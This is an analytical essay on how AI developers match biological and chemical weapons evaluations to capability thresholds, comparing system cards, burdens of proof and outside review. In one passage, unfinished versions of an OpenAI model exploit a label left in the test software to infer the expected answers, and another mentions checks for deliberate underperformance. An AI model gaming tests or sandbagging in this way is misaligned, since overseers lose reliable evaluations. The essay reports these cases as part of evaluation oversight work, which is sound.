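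Separate thresholds for novices and expert teams are therefore reasonable, but skill varies continuously and the thresholds cover only parts of the range. It is also unclear who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues limited their trial to people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work, and 18% of participants came from fields outside science and engineering, such as the humanities. Many participants had less training than the science or engineering graduate in Anthropic's example, so the trial may understate how much a model would help the people Anthropic has in mind.

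The researchers checked whether people with more biology experience benefited more from AI and found no clear sign that they did. But they could check this on only one task, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. No participant resembled the scientists in Anthropic's cases.

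## How system cards match test results to thresholds

A system card connects a test with a capability threshold in four steps. The developer runs the test, scores it, compares the score with a benchmark, and decides what the comparison means for the threshold. If the developer publishes its numbers, anyone can follow the first three steps. The fourth step is an argument, and it needs a lot of support when the test is done on a computer but the threshold concerns making and using a weapon.

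Most of the tests are proxy tests, which use safer tasks to stand in for an ability that nobody can responsibly test directly. Each has its own benchmark, separate from the capability threshold. Anthropic calls it a benchmark "of notable capability". OpenAI calls it an "indicative threshold", which is easy to confuse with its High and Critical thresholds. A model that passes an indicative threshold has done well on one test, but OpenAI still has to judge whether the model has reached High or Critical.

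Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is detailed enough to trace all four steps. Vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1, while everyone else gets the same model with stricter safeguards under the name Fable 5.1. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training, but found that it had not reached CB-2, its threshold for replacing scarce specialists.

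### From virology scores to CB-1

Anthropic gave the model two long virology tasks to see whether it could plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 benchmark for a notable result.

Anthropic calls these scores "end-to-end", but here the term refers to a complete plan for acquisition, while in CB-2 it covers everything from design to dissemination. As Anthropic describes the tasks, they don't include scale-up, formulation or delivery, so the scores don't show that the model planned a whole attack.

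The card also gives no human score for these tasks and doesn't explain why the benchmark is 0.80, though it refers readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions. Without a human score, it is hard to tell whether a good graduate student would also score 0.81 or fall far below it. A model that scored 0.79 on the first task would have missed the benchmark despite having practically the same ability.

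For the virology questions, Anthropic does use a human benchmark, the experts' average score of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the questions, which come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety. An answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones, so even experts get most of the questions wrong. Scoring 2.6 times as high as the experts therefore doesn't mean the model is 2.6 times as good at virology.

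Small score differences on this test mean very little. Two models swapped places when Anthropic recently updated how it runs the questions. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59.

Concluding from these scores that a model meets CB-1 requires several more assumptions. The model would have to help a person as well as it performs alone, and a person with an undergraduate science degree would have to be able to act on that help. Neither test compares people who have the model with people who don't, so the scores measure the model's ability, not its uplift. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason for caution because it found no clear gain for novices using models that already did well on written tests.

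The CB-1 threshold also includes deployment. An acquisition test fits the word "obtain" quite well, but if the model must also help people deploy the weapon, neither score is direct evidence that it can. A tester would have to assume that a model good at planning acquisition is also good at planning deployment, or that the person could deploy the weapon without the model's help.

These gaps matter less for CB-1 because Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway. If one of the assumptions is wrong, the company has protected a model that was less dangerous than it feared. The gaps matter more when a developer finds that a model is below a threshold, because a wrong assumption can then leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

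The card also states the CB-1 finding with three different degrees of confidence. Anthropic is most confident in the executive summary, where it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, it says it is difficult to be fully confident and describes its treatment of earlier models as conservative. After the automated tests, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The summary also makes the threshold sound narrower by describing CB-1 as help to "synthesize a known weapon", which leaves out deployment.

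### What the tests measured

The tests of Mythos 5.1 measured knowledge, planning and computer-based design. Anthropic reports no test in which anyone did physical work with the model's help. The last column of the table lists what else would have to be true for a strong result to imply that the model had reached the threshold.

| Test and threshold | Kind of ability | Result | Benchmark | What else would have to be true |
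|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Planning | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 | A person with basic training could carry out the plan and also manage deployment |
| Virology questions (CB-1) | Knowledge | 0.58 | 0.221, the expert average | The person could turn correct answers into practical success, including at deployment |
| Expert red teaming (both) | Planning and advice | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 from biology experts | None stated | Experts can tell from a written plan whether all of it would work |
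| Team exercise (both) | Planning | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists | None stated | Success on a defensive problem carries over to weapons work and deployment |
| Biological design (CB-2) | Computer-based design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile, then the top person | A team could make the design, find that it worked, and deploy it |
| Biological prediction (CB-2) | Computer-based design | Better than a specialised biology model | The specialised model's score | Good predictions lead to useful designs, which a team could then make and deploy |

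Only the red teaming covers the later stages directly. Anthropic had specialists and non-specialists try the model on the whole path to a biological or chemical weapon. But each expert gave one uplift rating and one feasibility rating to a whole scenario, so a model that was excellent at the early stages and poor at delivery could receive the same ratings as a model with the opposite strengths.

Anthropic ran several of these tests on an earlier version of the model, trained without the usual refusals, because the final version refused too often to show what it could do. Anthropic states at one point in the card that all the evaluations used the final version, but its more detailed account contradicts this. Using the earlier version affects the CB-2 finding, because Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses behind that finding were worse in the earlier version. It saw similar weaknesses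 in the final version, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

### Expert ratings and the team exercise

The experts rated uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 4 means it offers rare and crucial insights that a world-leading expert could offer, which is close to the wording of CB-2. The biology experts' median was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

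This scale is the most direct link between a test and a threshold in the card. An important limitation is that it relies on the experts' own opinions of how much the model would help. Someone who already knows a great deal may find a model's advice ordinary when the less experienced team that CB-2 concerns would find it invaluable.

The chemistry result is much harder to interpret because the experts disagreed. Two rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a score of 3, while a third gave it a 0. They may have tried different scenarios, questioned the model in different ways or understood the scale differently. With so few ratings, an average would not resolve the disagreement. CB-2 covers chemical as well as biological weapons, but none of the automated tests for either threshold is about chemistry.

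The results of the team exercise are the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Five biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours on a defensive problem, working with an expert in using language models. Only some of the biologists specialised in the relevant field. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the strongest team with a non-specialist biologist beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

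Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while the specialists kept a modest advantage. Since CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a specialist, this looks like evidence that Mythos 5.1 is getting close to the threshold.

The exercise is limited evidence of whether the model can replace specialists. Every team had the model, so the exercise compared generalists using AI with specialists using AI. A test of whether AI can replace specialists would give the model only to the generalists. The specialists had PhDs, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as the world-leading specialists that the CB-2 threshold refers to. There were only five teams, and they produced written plans that nobody carried out.

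### The design test and its 57 people

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, provided a test of whether a model can design new biological sequences and predict how well sequences will perform. Dyno had already given the test to 57 people, who were told to spend two to three hours on it. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the American labour market in machine learning for biology. The model made eight attempts, each with a two-hour limit on tool use.

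Anthropic set two benchmarks. A model passes the first if its average beats 75% of the people, and the second if its average beats the best person. Mythos 5.1 passed the first for both design and prediction. On prediction, it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person.

Anthropic concludes from this that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on such tasks. This claim is slightly stronger than the results support, because the card doesn't report that the model passed the second benchmark. Still, reliably beating three-quarters of a highly skilled group is a very good result.

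Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 much more time and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had gained little or nothing on one of them. Anthropic considers this relevant because real design projects involve learning from repeated attempts. The 57 people had no earlier attempts to learn from, so this version of the test has no human comparison.

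These results cover work done on a computer. They don't show whether a team could make what the model designs, in any quantity, or put it into usable form. The accompanying prediction test has the same limitation. On that test, Mythos 5.1 beat the specialised biology model used as the benchmark, but no people have taken the test.

### Why Anthropic found CB-2 not crossed

Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on one CB-2 test and the only benchmark on the other. The finding that it is below CB-2 therefore rests almost entirely on human judgements of its weaknesses. Anthropic gives four:

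- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new.
- It showed poor strategic judgement and tended to accept a user's assumptions instead of challenging them.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published research had found.
- It was poorly calibrated on technical matters, which means that its confidence and level of detail didn't match what the work required.

These weaknesses matter for the threshold because it takes expertise to notice them. If only a specialist would catch the model's mistakes, a team without a specialist will act on them, so the model hasn't replaced the specialist. This is a good argument, but it depends on the weaknesses being hard for users to fix. Anthropic found that better prompting and software around the model reduced them somewhat, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

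None of the four is specific to a late stage of the path. CB-2 lists formulation and dissemination, but Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend on the model being bad at either, because failure at any necessary part means the model hasn't reached an end-to-end threshold. If a later model has better ideas and judgement, Anthropic would need evidence about the remaining stages, and this card provides very little.

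### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Anthropic calls its two CB-2 tests early indicators that are necessary but insufficient, because a team that wanted to create a new weapon would need good design skills and much else. It also calls its automated tests as a group "necessary but not sufficient to make an informed CB risk determination", meaning that it needs the results as evidence for a sound decision but has to combine them with expert judgement.

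In the first use, a model that fails a test of a truly necessary skill is below the threshold, but passing removes only one reason to think so. Similarly, people must pass a theory test to get a driving licence, but those who pass may still drive badly.

Real tests are less clear-cut, but the asymmetry remains. In an invented example, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold. Of models that have reached it, 95% would pass a certain design test, but so would 80% of those that haven't. A pass raises the chance only to about 23%, while a failure lowers it to about 6%. This is why a series of impressive scores can barely change the estimated chance that a model has reached CB-2.

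A model's failure is this informative only if the test brought out its best work and the skill tested is necessary. OpenAI's latest tests show how much these two conditions matter.

### OpenAI's tests for High

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, states the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning to work in a laboratory, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed). Its four tests for the High threshold are all sets of questions about these skills.

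| Test for High | Questions | Benchmark | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts the model as above the benchmark on three of the four and, as a precaution, treats it as High. The questions are about practical work, but answering them tests knowledge. The inference is that a model that can explain why an experiment failed could help a novice make it succeed. That is plausible, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object that the deeper kind of tacit knowledge can't appear in a written question.

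Concluding from test scores that a model has reached High takes less inference than it does for CB-1, because High covers only help to "create" a threat and so doesn't require evidence about delivery. Even so, the tacit knowledge questions span what OpenAI describes as all five stages of creating a biological threat. They are the only automated test in either card that the developer says covers every stage.

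However, OpenAI publishes only the total score. Even a breakdown by stage would give only rough results. If the 60 questions were spread evenly, each stage would have 12, and a single answer would change a stage's score by about eight percentage points.

The result of this test depends on how refusals are counted. The raw score of 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers, well short of the benchmark. Counting the model's refusals to answer fully as correct adds the equivalent of 16 more, and OpenAI presents this higher figure as a cautious upper limit. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own testing, would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, assuming that none of the refusals had earned credit. Both methods put the model above 80%, but neither shows how it would have done on the questions it refused, which may well be the most sensitive ones.

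Astra also did worse relative to experts on published procedures than on unpublished ones, the opposite of what one might expect from a model trained largely on public text. The two tests had different experts and different kinds of errors to find, so their benchmarks don't measure the same thing, although a count of three out of four treats them as if they did. OpenAI doesn't state how many of the four tests a model must pass, and thinks two of them may now be too easy to be useful.

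OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions, but they compare the scores with different expert benchmarks. Anthropic uses the expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses an estimate of what the top fifth of experts achieve. A model that scored 26% would show notable capability by Anthropic's benchmark but fall below OpenAI's, so "above the expert benchmark" can mean two things even for a single test. The difference doesn't affect current models, which score far above both.

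### OpenAI's tests for Critical

For its upper threshold, OpenAI ran four tests of how well Astra makes predictions for biological design, and Astra fell short of the benchmark on all of them. It scored 0.53 against a benchmark of 0.60 on the first, 0.40 against 0.60 on the second and 0.45 against 0.75 on the third. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against 9.40. Three of the tests are new. OpenAI set their benchmarks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls the benchmarks preliminary.

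OpenAI concludes from these results that the model doesn't need to be treated as Critical. This reasoning fits the first route to Critical fairly well, since an expert trying to create a highly dangerous *novel* threat probably needs to design it well. If the model can't make useful predictions, it is unlikely to help much with the design.

It fits the second route poorly, because full automation counts even if the threat already exists, and making an existing threat doesn't require a new design. A model could therefore fail all four tests and still meet this condition. OpenAI may have other reasons for thinking that Astra is far from full automation, but the biological part of the card doesn't give them.

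Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a low score can mislead. On one, Astra scored 0%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had used a label the testers left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect. The other test graded designs against a computer program's predictions rather than laboratory results, so a model could in principle improve its score by copying the program's mistakes. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these problems, but they are also a reason not to trust the new tests too much until people have used them for longer.

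### What GPT-6.2 adds

OpenAI published its newest system card, for GPT-6.2, in November and rated the model High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes reported. OpenAI now separates the tests behind its ratings from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results support a finding and which are included for interest or future use.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests Turner hadn't seen before. One measures whether a model can predict which research hypotheses an experiment will support, and another measures whether it can invent new computational methods for biology. The third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can do on its own.

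The Sequitur test comes closest to testing the Critical threshold's condition about full automation, which the four Astra tests do not settle. Because the laboratory was simulated, the test covers the decisions a scientist would make but not the physical work. To connect the test to the threshold, OpenAI would have to show that real equipment behaves much as the simulation does and that a model could recover when the equipment behaves differently.

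SecureBio tested the larger of the two models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability.

### Google DeepMind's scenarios

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows the structure of Google's framework. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk begins with threat modelling, then assesses the CCL in about five pages and the TCL in one. It also covers additional fixed tests, independent outside testing, and whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

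Google adds a step, threat modelling, between the test score and the threshold. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explained that it looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful uplift, leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale. A test result then matters to the extent that it raises the estimated likelihood of one of these scenarios. This connects test results to real harm better than counting benchmarks passed, because the developer must decide which obstacles the model's help would remove.

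Google's method is also harder for outsiders to check. For Anthropic's virology questions, a reader can compare 0.58 with 0.221. For a Google result, the reader needs the score, the scenario and Google's estimate of how the score changes the scenario's likelihood. Google has not published its reference scenarios, so nobody can use the framework alone to link a score for biological knowledge to production, scale-up or delivery. A reader judging a Google finding would do better to start with the threat modelling and look for those stages there.

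Findings about Argon also become outdated quickly. Two weeks after Argon's release, Google introduced Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as the company's strongest model. A conclusion that Argon is below a threshold doesn't establish that Carbon is also below it.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model, like Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two models' results differed only modestly across the chemical and biological tests.

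The reason for the CB-2 finding is slightly different. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, so it may have improved on the others. If each new model removes one of the four weaknesses, the finding could stay the same for some time while the case for it steadily weakens. Comparing the reasons from one card to the next, as well as the conclusions, would reveal this.

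When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it noted that its expanded biological safeguards went beyond those on weaker models such as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 now has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The summary for Opus 5.5 describes CB-1 as relating to "the synthesis of non-novel weapons" and CB-2 as relating to the synthesis of novel ones. Like the Mythos 5.1 summary, it leaves out obtaining and deploying a weapon. The omission matters because Anthropic's automated tests also concentrate on the early and middle stages, so the wording may accurately describe what the company has measured.

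Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic kept the earlier arrangement, in which Fable has strong biology safeguards and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

### What the developers disclose and omit

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish enough for readers to check many individual scores, but they omit different information. The table compares the biological and chemical parts of the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

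| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Given for automated tests but not for expert ratings | Given for all eight current tests |
| Number of questions | Not given for the virology questions | Given for all four High tests |
| Human comparison | Given for the virology questions and the design test | Given for all four High tests but not for the Critical tests |
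| Expert red teaming | Ratings and the full scale | Mentioned, without ratings |
| Refusals | Uses a version trained without them where they would lower scores | Gives two scores for High tests and uses a version trained without them for some Critical results |
| Chemistry | A few expert ratings | No separate test; biology serves as the indicator |
| Why the model is below the upper threshold | Four weaknesses, explained in prose | All four scores below their benchmarks |
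| Results by stage | None | None |

OpenAI's card is easier to check because it compares a result of 0.40 with a cutoff of 0.60, but readers have to trust OpenAI that 0.60 is the right cutoff. Anthropic gives readers more reasoning to dispute, citing four weaknesses in the model to argue that it can't replace a specialist, but outsiders can't reproduce the expert sessions behind them. Anthropic also lists uplift trials among its methods and mentions them in its conclusions without reporting separate results from any. Those trials would be the best evidence about CB-1 because they measure uplift directly.

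The lack of results by stage is the biggest gap for anyone interested in production, scale-up or delivery. Anthropic's expert sessions and OpenAI's 60 questions both cover the whole path, so the companies could publish a rating for each broad stage, in the general terms their frameworks already use, without revealing any questions or answers.

A reasonable objection is that a public list of the stages where a model helps most could guide an attacker. A developer with this concern could show the ratings only to a government institute, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for hazardous details, and let the institute state publicly whether the tests covered the later stages at all.

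## What developers decide when the evidence is inconclusive

Many test results don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer's response then depends on where it puts the burden of proof. If it has to rule the danger in, it strengthens safeguards only when it has good evidence that the model has reached the threshold, so an inconclusive result leaves them unchanged. If it has to rule the danger out, it strengthens safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold, which means strengthening them when the result is inconclusive.

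In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did no better than those without it, but the results were also compatible with AI more than doubling their success rate. A developer that acts only if uplift has been shown would not act on this evidence, while one that must rule uplift out would have to assume that the model helps.

The burden of proof also affects how much a developer gains from good tests. Weak tests suit a developer that acts only on proof of danger, because they rarely prove anything. A developer that must rule out danger gains nothing from a weak test, so it has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

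In principle, the right burden of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a model has reached the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth applying when *p* > *C*/*L*. For example, if they would cost $100 million in blocked research and prevent $5 billion in expected harm from a model that has reached the threshold, they are worth applying when *p* is above 2%.

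The harms could be far larger than that. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August, quotes an estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. This favours requiring developers to rule danger out. But the frameworks don't specify how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before the developer acts, so outsiders can tell where the developer put the burden of proof only after each decision.

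### The first precautionary decisions

Anthropic had mixed evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. People with Claude wrote much better acquisition plans than people without it, but a small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no sign that an earlier version of Claude helped. The pilot had only eight participants, and its tasks were fairly basic. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which gave Anthropic less reason to trust that a lack of practical skill would stop a novice.

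Anthropic applied stronger safeguards as a precaution and then had to show that they worked. It argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the safeguards meet its own standard, though the public version of the report is redacted.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article from August 2025, describes this as a switch from arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities to arguing that it is safe even if it has them. Until May 2025, developers relied on the first argument. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and relied on the second.

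OpenAI switched to a precautionary approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability. It had described its previous generation of models, which included o3-pro, as lacking dangerous abilities. The article argues that no developer had shown this for that generation. If so, developers had been treating a lack of proof that their models were dangerous as evidence that they were safe, and the 2025 decisions reversed that burden of proof.

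The second argument, that the developer is treating the model as dangerous, can be as weak as the first if the developer doesn't show that its safeguards work. The article finds that Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their filters work, while Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own and xAI's claims were dubious.

According to Volz, Anthropic now says that last year's models could not give meaningful help, and that newer ones led it to tighten its safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have taken its precaution for Opus 4 earlier than necessary. Acting too early is better than waiting, because a company that waits until it needs a safeguard has no time to find the safeguard's faults.

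### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google's formal step for doubtful cases is to set an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL), as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information.

The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL has to cover the progress models make between assessments. On an invented scale, suppose the CCL is at 80, models gain 3 points a month and Google assesses them every four months. The alert threshold should be no higher than 68. If models start to gain 6 points a month, it should drop to 56, or Google should test more often. Google says it may do either if the "safety buffer" becomes too small.

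When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts as needed, and prepares a response plan. Most plans involve applying safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Moving an alert threshold makes sense if a model reached it because a test was too easy. But because Google can move the threshold, an alert commits the company only to an investigation and a plan, not to any particular safeguard. The framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a change corrected a faulty threshold or suppressed a valid warning. Google could fix this by reporting each change and the reasons for it.

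The alert threshold also doesn't make the final decision easier. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if it finds that the model has reached neither the CCL nor the lower Tracked Capability Level, but it doesn't specify how certain it must be of that finding.

### One system card, two burdens of proof

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a version with stricter safeguards, Fable 5. Their shared system card sets a different burden of proof for each threshold. CB-1 covers help to people with basic training, and Anthropic would classify the model as having crossed it "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". CB-2 covers replacing scarce specialists, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it but was "near the border".

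The strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise similar to the one Anthropic later reported for Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, three of them specialists in the relevant field, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better, but it fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

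Anthropic weighed this against the model's poor ideas and poor strategic judgement, which it later also cited for Mythos 5.1. It added two general reasons for doubt: AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best out of a model still takes expertise in both science and AI.

A planning trial for the same card reported results by stage, which is rare. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most in delivery and the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, Anthropic lists scaling among the obstacles the model could not overcome. These results support the finding on CB-2. But the participants were rating help with written plans, so their ratings can't show how the model would affect actual production.

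Anthropic also says it couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work. It lists this among the limitations that count most against the model having crossed the CB-2 threshold, and says it makes the others worse. But an untested design might work or fail. Under the burden of proof Anthropic used for CB-1, the missing test would have been a reason to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

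Despite its finding, Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model might well have crossed the threshold Anthropic used until May, which concerned uplift rather than replacing a specialist. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts, though he agrees that it took the danger very seriously in practice.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict frontier biology research and pass blocked requests to a less capable model. It also began a programme to give vetted users fuller access for beneficial work. It kept its protection against model theft at the existing level, and conceded that a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. In July, Anthropic made the same two findings for Claude Opus 5.

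### What does the threshold still do?

Anthropic had already done most of what its policy plans for a model at CB-2. If it had found that Mythos 5 crossed that threshold, it would mainly have added further study of the threat and recommendations to policymakers. Both are useful, but neither would have changed what a user could get from the model.

Anthropic says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if its safeguards already keep the risk low, because the answer then matters less (the question is "less load-bearing", in Anthropic's words).

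There is a good case for this caution. Nobody can responsibly test the full path to a weapon, so a developer that waited for proof might get it only from an attack. Anthropic was also unsure whether its model had crossed a threshold that it was close to, and acting at that point is better than arguing over the answer. The main drawback is that the filters block some legitimate research. Anthropic admits that it put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable sooner.

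The first objection is that thresholds were originally meant to settle what a developer would do before it had a finished model and a launch date. Mowshowitz still takes such policies seriously, but he no longer expects developers to follow them literally. He expects a developer to find a way round its threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act anyway if an obviously risky model falls just short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he wants developers to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because companies in a hurry will find excuses.

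A safeguard that a developer adds at its own discretion is also easier to remove. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year. That may have been right, since overly broad filters also do harm. But without a threshold finding to justify the safeguards, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging when it is safe to relax them.

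The finding also matters when safeguards fail, because the danger then depends on what the model can do, which is what a capability threshold measures. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters had not covered traffic from about 50,000 contractors at outside firms who help improve its models. Its review found no clearly concerning misuse, and it considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it also expects that similar problems may exist, and it has raised its rating of February's risk from very low to low.

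A developer that relies less on the threshold has to rely more on its estimate of the overall risk, which is even harder to check. For novel weapons, Anthropic puts the chance that any one hostile group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the group then uses the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. The product of the high figures is 400 times the product of the low ones. Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low. He also objects that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps, so even this estimate requires a judgement about the model's abilities.

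Anthropic was right to add the safeguards to Fable 5, but it would have done even better to also publish the conditions under which it would remove them. That would have turned a discretionary decision into a commitment.

### Does missing evidence favour "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, argues that the upper thresholds are biased towards a finding of "not crossed". A developer needs evidence that a model comes close to helping with the whole path to a weapon to find that it has crossed CB-2, but only has to name one missing or uncertain part to find that it hasn't. Some part will always be uncertain because a full test would be unethical, so the bias can arise without bad faith.

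A developer that insists on a positive result at every stage of a path could miss a dangerous model even if each test is fairly good. Suppose a model can help with all four stages of a path, and each stage has a test that detects this 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four detect it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the developer would miss the model about 59% of the time.

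The argument applies more to some thresholds than others. Anthropic's evidence on CB-1 is also incomplete, yet the company treats its models as having crossed that threshold. Gaps in the evidence favour "not crossed" only if the developer has to show that the danger exists, and they favour it most when the threshold covers the whole path, as CB-2 does. Requiring the developer to show that the danger is absent would remove much of the bias without changing the threshold.

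As another remedy, the essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck and use data that a developer can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task or how often a person has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Partial evidence would then be a reason to strengthen safeguards, and the developer would have to justify not strengthening them.

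Mythos 5 would probably have set off a warning level based on time saved. In the defensive exercise, teams using the model had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. With eight-hour days, even the lowest estimate is 20 times as long. But no team worked without the model, so the comparison rests on the graders' opinion, and a real trigger would need a proper comparison group.

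The essay doesn't claim enough expertise to define the levels, and choosing them would be difficult. Developers would be tempted to set them for the stages that are easiest to measure, usually knowledge and planning. Help with an easy stage hardly changes the overall chance of an attack, so such levels could trigger many warnings about minor risks and none about the serious ones. Useful levels would have to cover the stages that stop people. If those include production and scale-up, developers would need better tests of them than they have published so far.

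Google can change its alert thresholds after a model reaches them, and warning levels would also need protection from this problem. A developer could publish each level before testing and apply any changes only to later models.

### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but they had concerns about how Anthropic came to that conclusion. The finding depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

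They also suspected that one of the design tests didn't bring out Mythos 5.1's best work, and estimated that the people who took it had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger budget for the model could matter mainly on the harder of the test's two benchmarks, since it had already passed the other.

The reviewers were most worried that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. At a minimum, they want an assessor to see all the non-public data behind a finding, ask the developer follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work.

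An assessor with such access can reach a different view from the developer. METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger of AI automating research, using material that Anthropic hadn't published. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and Anthropic expected to revise the text. The review shows that an informed outsider can find gaps in an argument that looks complete to the developer's own staff, though it doesn't show that the section on weapons was also weak.

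Anthropic's oversight trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web reports that it didn't request one for the August report. A review would have been particularly useful because that report covered both a reworded CB-2 threshold and a long failure of the filters.

The quality of an outside review depends on its terms. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters and states publicly if its access was insufficient. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, keeps control of its analysis, and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts material, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

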